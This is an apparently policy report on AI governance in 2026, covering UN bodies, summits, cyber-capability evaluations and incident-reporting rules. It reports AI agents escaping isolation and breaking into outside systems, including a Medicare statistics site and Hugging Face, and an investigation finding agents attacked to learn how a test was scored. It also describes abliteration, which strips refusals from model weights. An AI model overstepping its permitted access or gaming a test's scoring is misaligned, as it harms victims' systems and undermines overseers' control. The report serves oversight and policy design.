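The UN General Assembly created two bodies in 2025, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every member state. The panel has about 40 experts from 37 countries, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, according to RFI's *AI Is Fuelling the 'Digital Colonisation' of Africa, Warns UN Scientist*. Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel. Bengio also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, so agreement between the panel and the report is weaker evidence than it may look.

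The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026. *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI* (Phillips, 2026) highlights an example from it about Tigrinya, a language with 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. In machine translations, "smallpox" became "syphilis", and a patient was told that the intravenous antibiotics they had received were insecticides. The panel estimated that only about 1,000 of the world's 7,000 languages have the foundations for meaningful inclusion in AI systems.

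A government that cannot examine a frontier model itself has to trust someone who can, so the panel's independence matters a great deal to the countries it is meant to help. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the panel names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but does not say how much each gave, and that it published no declarations of its members' interests. The paper's stronger point is that the panel criticises developers for assessing their own systems, yet relies heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do. The paper does not claim that anyone has captured the panel.

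The Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). In *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) counted more than 4,200 participants and 170 countries.

Guterres later said that 111 of the countries had never taken part in any discussion of AI, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*. That can hardly be literally true, because it would leave about 50 or 60 countries with some experience, and 88 countries and organisations had endorsed India's declaration five months earlier. He may have meant a narrower kind of discussion. But many of these governments had no part in the Bletchley and Seoul meetings, where a much smaller group drew up the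 first lists of risks.

Such wide participation led to a vague agenda. Schlaepfer (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Should Tackle the AI Language Gap*, called the draft programme "predictably generic" and wanted delegates to focus on languages. The co-chairs' summary records recurring themes, such as closing AI divides and protecting children. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, told the meeting that existing commitments needed financing and measurable progress (*First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026).

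### Shanghai: a new organisation

Ten days after the Dialogue opened, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). President Xi Jinping presented it as China's response to the Global South's call, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The founders include Brazil, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa. Kenya is the only founder that also belongs to the Network, according to the list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*.

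The agreement came into force on 26 November with 38 signatories, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). WAICO is meant to help members exchange experience and technology, coordinate national strategies, run joint research and education projects, and use AI in industry and medicine. Its stated aims include safe AI, but model testing is not one of these tasks.

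WAICO may give its members training and technology sooner than the UN can, but it is less clearly suited to providing evaluators they trust. A Kenyan official who doubts an American evaluation of an American model has the same reason to doubt an evaluation of a Chinese model by a body that China founded and hosts. WAICO could reduce this problem by letting members from several regions run the tests and publish their logs.

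### Bridgetown: a call for a common framework

Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Advance estimates of attendance ranged from about 150 to more than 250 people, some of them online. The organisers expected ministers from Norway and Finland, heads of AI safety institutes, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

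Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that recent hacking by AI models had prompted the meeting. He also wanted a broader view of the danger, because risks "do not arise only at the frontier" and can arise wherever people use AI without safeguards or an understanding of local conditions (Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*).

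In his speech, Guterres asked for comparable assessments, common terminology, shared lessons from serious incidents, and stronger local capacity to test AI, according to WAM (2026). Comparable assessments and common terminology would let Barbados read a British test report without guessing what the testers meant. Barbados would learn about failures elsewhere from the shared lessons, and with local testing capacity it could check whether the same failures happen at home.

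He and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, then called on states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks. It would include independent evaluation of advanced models and support for every country to carry out the measures. Gill stressed that it would be neither a treaty nor a uniform set of rules.

When asked, Mottley said an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados. She also wanted the right to cut off a model in an emergency as a condition of buying it. Barbados is too small a customer to get such terms alone, but a group of Caribbean or African buyers might.

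The summit produced no firm funding commitments. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reports that the hosts' declaration repeats the $3 billion target without naming a donor, and that there is no evidence of a commitment from the US or Chinese government. The UN does have a network of 27 capacity-building centres in five regions. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to take the framework to the second Dialogue in May 2027.

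### What it takes to test a chatbot in Tagalog

Bhatia and colleagues use the example of reproductive health advice in Tagalog to argue that test questions must be in the right language and also reflect what people in the country ask and what keeps them from getting care. The Philippine health ministry would need such tests if it were choosing between two models for a chatbot on pregnancy and contraception.

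Midwives and doctors might write 600 test questions for the ministry in the words that patients use. A smaller set would cost less but be much less reliable. A model that gives dangerous advice 5 per cent of the time would answer 50 questions without a dangerous answer about once in 13 tries, but it would practically never do so with 600.

Most of the cost is staff time. If two Tagalog-speaking clinicians each grade every answer from both models, at five minutes an answer, the grading takes 200 hours in total, or five weeks of full-time work for one person. An AI judge would be far quicker, but the one in the Network's language test missed more than half of the bad answers in a Japanese sample. The ministry also needs someone who can run the models, check the logs and calculate the margins of error.

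The ministry can test the public version of a commercial model as an ordinary customer. It would need the developer's consent only to test a version without safeguards or to test a model before release. Even Britain lost pre-release access for a time in 2026. The Call for Control, which Norway and Finland launched in September, also has a clause on access to evaluation.

Computing is a smaller obstacle here because the ministry only has to send 1,200 questions to two companies' services. Schlaepfer notes that developers usually charge by the token, and that text in less common languages often splits into more tokens than the same text in English, so each question may cost more. If the test included patients' records, the ministry would need secure computers of its own. It could rent computing power to run a downloadable model, or share machines with its neighbours, an idea raised in Bridgetown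 that is still only a proposal.

The questions are the best investment because the ministry can use them to test every later model, provided it keeps most of them secret. In a brief published the day before the Bridgetown summit, the UN panel similarly found that data and the rules for managing it have the highest reuse value but attract the least investment, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026).

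A permanent institute costs more than a single test. Digital Watch reports that Canada gave its institute C$50 million and that the EU AI Office started with €46.5 million. Both sums are small next to the proposed fund, 1% of which would be three times the American institute's 2024/25 budget. Guterres originally described the fund as a way to build general AI capacity, and in Bridgetown he also linked it to local safety testing, so how much evaluators get will depend on the fund's eventual rules.

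### Is this safety work?

Supporters of capacity building argue that AI systems fail where nobody tests them. For example, a doctor who does not read Tigrinya would not notice the errors in the Tigrinya translations. Leading speech recognition systems have error rates below 6 per cent in English and above 60 per cent in Yoruba (Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* (2026)). The panel's brief also found that people can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little digital text (UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*).

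Most of this evidence is about poor performance, which can injure patients but is not catastrophic. The Network found that safeguards were on average only slightly weaker outside English, but it tested languages in which a member had fluent staff. Models may well do worse in languages that no institute can check.

The opposing view is that all this dilutes work on the gravest risks. When the panel's report came out in July, Bengio said science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, and the panel found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking (dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*). American and Chinese institutions produced 94 of the 107 notable models of 2025. A few strong evaluators with access to those institutions could therefore examine most of the models that might cause a catastrophe,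 and a hundred new institutes elsewhere would add little. The broad agendas in New Delhi and Geneva also suggest that grave risks get less attention when every government adds its own concerns.

The two kinds of work show little sign yet of competing for money, since the fund has no named donors. They also need mostly different people. For example, midwives who grade answers in Tagalog would not otherwise be testing for biological weapons. The two seem more likely to compete for ministers' attention and for the time of the few experts who could train new institutes, but nobody has measured either.

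Some capacity building also reduces grave risks directly. For example, criminals anywhere can use a jailbreak that works in Kiswahili. High-income countries have about 500 teams that respond to digital incidents and low-income countries have six, according to figures Gill cited before Bridgetown. There are several times as many rich countries as poor ones, but that explains only a small part of the gap. An AI-assisted attack on a poor country could therefore spread for longer before anyone stopped it or warned others.

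Governments should therefore treat language tests and incident teams as safety priorities, and leave data centres and general digital training to development policy. How they pay for the testing also matters. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) argues that the UN's plans rely on private investment and may deepen countries' dependence on the same large companies. This dependence would be a particular problem for an institute whose computers came from a company it had to test.

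The panel suggests that countries can avoid many risks by adapting openly available models to local needs. This would make them less dependent on any one supplier, but a health ministry that fine-tunes one of these models would have to test for itself whether the safeguards still work.

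## 2026: cyber capabilities, escaped agents and the sharing of incident reports

The Network did not make cyber capability a separate topic when it chose its subjects in November 2024. It became a top priority for governments in 2026 because AI models began to complete long attacks on simulated computer networks without human help, and because agents that AI companies were training or testing broke into real organisations, including an Australian government agency.

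The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber defence and electronic intelligence agency, issued more than 4,400 cyber warnings in a year, 80 per cent more than the year before, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). Such a count can also rise because an agency searches more thoroughly for threats, so controlled tests are better evidence of what AI adds.

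### A simulated attack in 32 steps

UK AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 computers in four sections. An AI model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over entirely. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete the attack. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3.

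Ten attempts are a small sample. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate from about 11 to 60 per cent, and one that succeeds 6 times from about 31 to 83 per cent, so the improvement from April to May could be due to chance. But the newer version also completed a second simulated attack, on a network that controls industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the April version had never done.

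At a success rate of 30 per cent, an attacker who makes five independent attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent, of succeeding at least once. In a real company, however, the first failed attempt might set off an alarm, and staff would then be watching for the second. The simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for triggering an alert. The designers also built in a route to the goal, which a real network may not have.

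The institute therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody had given it network access. The institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The finding is narrower than many headlines suggested, but plenty of town councils and small firms probably have weakly defended systems.

The institute also estimates how long a cyber task can be, in expert working time, before models fall below 80 per cent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. The length would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but nobody can say by how much, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved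 all six every time.

### How long before everyone has it

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. None of this is possible once people have downloaded a model's weights. Defenders therefore have until comparable downloadable models appear to prepare for what the best closed models can do.

In July, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on that attack than a seven-month-old model that was not among the best even when it was new, so the estimate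 understates DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on long attacks. The institute considers the results on long attacks weaker evidence because it has so few such tests.

Safeguards hardly hindered the testers, who asked again when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused. A full-length run with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about $1.19 at the developer's listed prices, compared with roughly $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. The institute warns that its estimate does not predict how soon downloadable models will match Mythos Preview, which came out after the closed models in this comparison.

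An early indication came the same month, when the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to publish the weights. It completed the 32-step attack in 1 of 10 attempts, according to CAISI (2026), about three months after Mythos Preview first did. It was much less reliable than the strongest American models, reaching step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for them. On a set of 41 recent flaws in browser software, it never gained full control of the target, whereas the strongest models did so for 20 on average.

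This is a useful example of joint cyber testing, because two governments agreed on tests of a dangerous ability and published the results within a week of the model's release. It was also politically easy, since the model came from neither country and neither government had to expose one of its own companies.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In June, an OpenAI agent got into a website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. In July, OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep isolated attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an American research organisation, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was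 scored.

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models broke into three outside organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly. The earliest break-in was in April.

The full number of incidents is unknown. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about cybersecurity incidents in which its agents did things nobody had intended, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The company was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for more. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of an Australian government site (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

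Governments had listed cyberattacks and loss of control as separate risks, but these incidents belong partly to both. The loss of control was mild because the companies could stop the agents once they noticed, although noticing sometimes took weeks.

The incidents also show a gap in government testing, which mostly happens shortly before a model's release. These agents did their damage earlier, inside the companies, some of them during safety tests. An institute that tests a model's hacking skill could cause the same kind of accident. A shared standard for isolating test systems would be an obvious joint project for the Network, and much of it would reveal nothing about weapons or national defences.

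### The Medicare case, day by day

The Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November after a senator asked for them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the breach. All times are Canberra time, and it was still 18 June in the United States when the breach occurred.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
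| 19 June | An agent researching medical spending opens non-public files on the Medicare statistics site | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security problems to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
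| 15 September | Staff confirm that the site has a weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the effect on privacy as minor. But OpenAI appears to have found the breach only when it later reviewed its agents' past runs, so it might have taken just as long to find a more serious one.

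If an international rule had required companies to report such an event within 72 hours of discovering it, OpenAI would have had to tell Australia by 15 August, counting from 12 August. That is 26 days earlier than it did. If the report had gone to an office staffed around the clock, the Prime Minister's office might have heard within a day instead of nine. Together, these changes would have cut the total from 92 days to about 58. OpenAI may have known before 12 August, in which case the reduction would have been larger.

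Most of the delay would have remained, however, because a deadline that starts at discovery does not help companies discover incidents sooner. For that, they need to monitor their agents as they run. OpenAI says it now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm if they misuse the internet. In the week before the October hearing, it told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours.

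Australia could get some of this from a national law, since OpenAI does business there. An international rule would matter more to the owners of other affected systems, because many of the organisations that OpenAI notified may be in countries with no reporting law and little influence over an American company. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach in August and the United States had passed on a warning, other governments could have checked their own systems a month earlier. The rule would not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI apparently had not yet found the June breach when its agents attacked the platform in July.

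### Existing rules for reporting incidents

Cybersecurity law already has tight deadlines, and Europe's code for general-purpose AI models applies the idea to developers.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU's NIS2 Directive, 2022 | Providers of essential and important services | National authority or incident team | 24 hours, with more detail after 72 hours and a final report within a month |
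| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, 2022 | Operators of critical infrastructure | Federal cyber agency | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom |
| EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | Developers that signed its safety chapter | EU AI Office | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |

Both cybersecurity laws require the victim to report, which would not have helped in the Medicare case because Services Australia did not know it was a victim. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email. The duty to report has to fall on whoever runs the agent, as it does for signatories of the European code.

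The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) gives countries a common vocabulary. It defines an incident as an event in which an AI system leads to harm, for example to people's health, their rights or critical infrastructure, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm. In 2025 the OECD added a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, seven of which are mandatory in any report. This lets countries compare and count events and learn which kinds of system fail most often. However, the framework sets no deadline for reporting and does not require anyone to report.

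The Medicare breach is hard to classify under these terms. An AI agent broke into a government computer, but nobody has shown any harm to patients, so some officials could classify it as only a hazard.

### Six parts of a system for sharing incidents

The Medicare case is a good guide to what such a system needs. The definition of an incident should cover any case in which an agent enters a system without its owner's permission, whether or not it does harm. Companies should also report near misses. Just before the breach, the same agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. Immediate reports of every blocked attempt would overwhelm governments, so a monthly summary would be enough for those.

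A severity scale can decide who hears about an event and how fast. A simple one might look like this:

| Level | What happened | Example | Who hears first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent broke its limits but entered no outside system | The failed attempt on the other health agency | The company's home government, in a monthly summary |
| 2 | An agent entered an outside system, with no serious harm known | Medicare | The system's owner and both governments |
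| 3 | Many agents or victims were involved, or an essential service failed | Hugging Face | Every participating government |

Companies would start with the highest level that seemed plausible and correct it later, because letting them wait until they knew the harm would give them a reason to delay.

OpenAI gave this reason for its silence. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". Staged deadlines deal with this problem. The first notice might be due 24 hours after a company has good reason to suspect a breach, and need only give the time, the system affected, the model involved and whether the agent is still active. The explanation could follow within days, and the final report within a month or two.

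The recipient was the weakest point on the Australian side. OpenAI wrote to a public inbox at Services Australia, and the staff who read it passed the news up through the agency before anyone told the country's AI safety institute. Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident* reports that auditors in 2024 found the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective". ANAO, the national audit office, records that the agency agreed to ten recommendations. Each country needs one contact point that companies know and that always has someone on duty. Low-income countries, which have very few incident teams, would probably need to share regional ones.

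Confidentiality rules should separate what an owner needs to repair a system from what other governments need to search for similar breaches. The owner must know exactly where the weakness is, but a foreign government usually needs only the dates, the type of target and the traces that the agent left in the logs. A criminal could not learn how to get in from those details.

Governments most easily neglect follow-up once an incident leaves the news. Someone has to check that the company has fixed the cause and that the system's owner has closed the gap, and then tell others what to change. Australia's review is a poor model for this. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government published 18 recommendations but not the findings behind them. Services Australia also helped carry out the review, even though its own response was part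 of the incident. An independent investigator would be better placed to criticise both the company and the agency.

### Secrecy and liability

Companies can currently choose whether to report most of these incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome a legal duty to report (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*). Members of the US Congress have proposed such a duty for dangerous AI behaviour, but the United States has no general reporting system yet. It is not surprising that the two companies with the most publicised incidents support a duty, because a company that reports voluntarily gets bad publicity that a less honest competitor avoids.

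Liability can discourage companies from reporting incidents. Australia is considering an offence of "failure to prevent" harm, which could apply to a developer whose model does damage if the developer had not taken reasonable measures, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. A company that reports an incident might then be giving prosecutors evidence against itself. A company that searches its records thoroughly will also find more to report than one that never looks, so if the law punishes companies for what they find, they have a reason not to search.

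Aviation has dealt with the same problem for decades. The US aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for pilots who unintentionally break a rule and promptly report it to a confidential safety system, but not for deliberate violations or crimes. An AI rule could protect companies that monitor their agents properly and report incidents on time, and reserve the heaviest fines for those that hide incidents or fail to look for them. Victims should still be able to claim compensation. The proposed Australian offence is compatible with such a rule, because a developer that took reasonable measures would have a defence.

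There are also good reasons to keep some reports secret for a while. A public notice about an unrepaired weakness could attract other intruders. The released emails show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. That was a fair concern while technicians were still working on the site, but not once the repair was finished. After that, the more likely motive for secrecy is embarrassment, which a company and a government agency may share. I would therefore set a deadline for publishing a summary, perhaps 30 days after the repair, with extensions only if an independent body agrees.

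Some agencies that defend computer systems, such as the Australian Signals Directorate and the US National Security Agency (NSA), also break into foreign ones. A government may hesitate to tell such an agency in another country about an unrepaired weakness in its own network. This is another argument for sharing traces of the agent rather than details of the weakness, and for sending reports first to a body that does only defence.

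Australia's rules are not yet settled. On 10 November it announced that companies would have to report immediately when their models go rogue, in the words of CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. It also promised a new safety regulator and independent checks of frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). But the recommendation it accepted only asks officials to "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendation creates no duty and gives no start date. The government expects to introduce a bill in early 2027, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Nach OpenAI-Vorfall*.

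### Agreements among allies

Most cooperation on cyber risk in 2026 was between close partners. In April, Liz Kendall, then the British technology secretary, said the United Kingdom would work with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, because the United States and China dominate the technology. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that other countries had become interested after the test of Mythos Preview. Britain could offer them expertise in testing but could not promise access to American models.

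The first agreement of the year, with Australia, followed on 25 May. The two countries' institutes would share what they learned about AI capabilities, do research together and exchange staff, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. The Medicare breach came less than four weeks later. The agreement made no difference to how it unfolded, because the Australian institute did not hear about the breach until three months after it happened and could not have shared information about it sooner.

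On 22 June, three days after the breach, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued their *statement on the AI shift in cyber risk*. They warned business leaders that AI would transform attacks and defences within months. They advised companies to disconnect systems that do not need to be online, install security updates faster, replace unsupported software, restrict access and rehearse their response to an attack.

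The agencies admitted that this advice was not new, and they took on no new obligations towards one another, so critics could fairly call it little more than public information. But the measures work against human criminals, downloadable models and escaped agents. Governments can also promote them without access to a secret model, so they could share the advice with every country.

The British–Canadian agreement of 13 October goes further on information sharing. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists common security standards, regular exchanges on new capabilities and test methods, and the use of Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports. The two governments will also "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, a weaker promise. The Five Eyes channels suit Britain and Canada, but France and Germany, the other two middle powers that Kendall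 named, are not Five Eyes members, and neither are the Network members Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. If the most useful warnings go only through Five Eyes, most of the institutes' partners will receive them late.

The American approach is national, voluntary and partly secret. President Trump signed an order on 2 June under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners (A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*). The order required officials to set up classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be covered, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that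 the order rules out any compulsory licence. The White House said it had finished the scheme by the August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

The order also provides for a clearinghouse on AI and cybersecurity, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026). Allies would gain most if the clearinghouse also passed warnings to foreign governments, and will gain less from the classified tests because they cannot repeat them.

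The tests would probably not have prevented the Medicare breach either, because they take place before a model goes to outside partners, and the agent was working inside OpenAI without the usual safeguards. None of the allies' agreements requires a company or government to warn another country about an escaped agent within a fixed number of hours. The US–China incident channel and the alert system in the Paris Declaration, both from later in the year, are closer to what the case called for.

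## September to December 2026: what heads of government put first

In the autumn of 2026, heads of government took up subjects they had mostly left to ministers and AI safety institutes. Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission called for control of frontier AI models on 21 September. The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents later that week. Nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration on AI safety in Paris on 9 November.

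### The Call for Control

Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and President Alexander Stubb of Finland started *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), and gave the summer's break-ins by AI agents as a reason. It contains one request each to companies, governments and the members of the United Nations.

The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before release and evaluations by independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure countries in all regions have access to expertise and evaluation they can trust. They ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability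 thresholds.

Asking companies for mandatory tests is odd, because a company can drop a test it imposes on itself unless a legislature or regulator stops it. The signatories did not promise to legislate, although one of them, Australia, announced plans for compulsory safeguards seven weeks later.

Convening states when a model crosses a threshold is the newest and least developed idea in the Call. Someone has to decide whether the model has crossed it, and at present companies apply their own thresholds. If a meeting depended on a company's own rating, the company could avoid the meeting by rating its model lower.

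Under the International Health Regulations, a government assesses whether an outbreak is serious, is unusual, could spread abroad, or could lead to limits on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the government has 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization, whose head can then convene an emergency committee. States could write similar criteria for AI, such as whether a model can attack a network without human help and whether anyone can download it. However, the health committee's advice does not bind governments, so a similar meeting about a dangerous model might end without anyone restricting it.

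### The Security Council divides

Two days after the Call, France used its turn as president of the UN Security Council to hold a meeting on AI. Zhang (2026) reports in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* that this was the second time the Council had formally taken up the subject, after a debate in 2023. Xinhua's Chinese-language report lists only four invited speakers, none from DeepSeek or Moonshot: Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face.

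Three of the four asked for a way to report AI incidents across borders. Bengio wanted a common definition of an incident and a shared reporting mechanism. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted fast reporting and secure channels for governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure to warn one another about new weaknesses. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for international reporting of serious incidents. He also proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

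None of these proposals addresses the problem that safeguards against hacking can also stop people who are trying to repair the damage. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face said that while OpenAI's agents were attacking his company, it relied on a Chinese model for its defence because comparable American tools had more restrictions, The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports. Governments could agree in advance which defenders may use less restricted models during an attack and who would give them access.

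The governments disagreed about who should make the rules. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted countries to write them together within the UN. Michael Kratsios, the American representative, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Russia's deputy ambassador also wanted each state to decide on its own controls, though he accepted consensus-based talks between governments. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported better regulation and joint emergency response, but used much of his speech to attack powers that try to keep their technological lead through monopoly.

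A binding Security Council resolution needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States and Russia both favour national control, so the Council is very unlikely to adopt binding rules on AI soon.

### The Paris Declaration

Developers as well as governments signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). Its three sets of commitments are more specific than the promises in the Call.

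The first commitment is to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with a focus on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could also hold test methods and risk assessments. They expect the Network to help make results comparable. The repository will be the easiest part of the declaration for outsiders to judge, because they can see whether it exists and what it contains. But the evaluations that matter most for grave risks are usually sensitive, and the signatories did not settle who decides what is too sensitive to publish.

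In the second set, the governments recognised that laws need to clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Suppose an American company develops an agent, a Dutch firm runs it, and it disables a hospital's computers in Sierra Leone. The hospital would need to know whom it can sue, in which country and under whose law. The declaration leaves all of this to later legislation.

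Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to be able to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". The quoted phrase is a useful addition because the summer's agents escaped at that stage.

However, the developers promised less on outside testing than the Call asks for. They will support independent evaluation where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing arrangements, so a company can keep the arrangements it already has. The signatories also commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This commitment would have more force, but only in countries that have such standards.

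The signatories acknowledged the danger of abliteration, a technique that finds the part of a model's internal activity that makes it refuse requests, then edits the weights to remove it. Anyone who has downloaded a model can attempt this. The signatories want to address the danger while preserving the benefits of downloadable models, but they don't explain how.

The third set covers warnings. The signatories call rapid alert systems essential and see value in agreeing on how to classify incidents and sharing timely information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents". That phrase covers more than the OECD's definition of an incident, which requires harm.

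The Medicare breach would therefore have been easier to classify, but it probably would not have been reported any sooner. The signatories set no time limit, named no office to receive a warning, and promised only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They were firmer about whistleblowers, committing to offer secure channels through which employees can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Such reports might reveal an incident before the company is ready to announce it.

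### Who signed, and who did not

The Call's original list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the number of countries as 21, probably because Finland was counted twice. The list stayed open, so more leaders may have joined since.

| | Countries |
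|---|---|
| Only the Call | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Both | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway |
| Only the Paris Declaration | France, Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |

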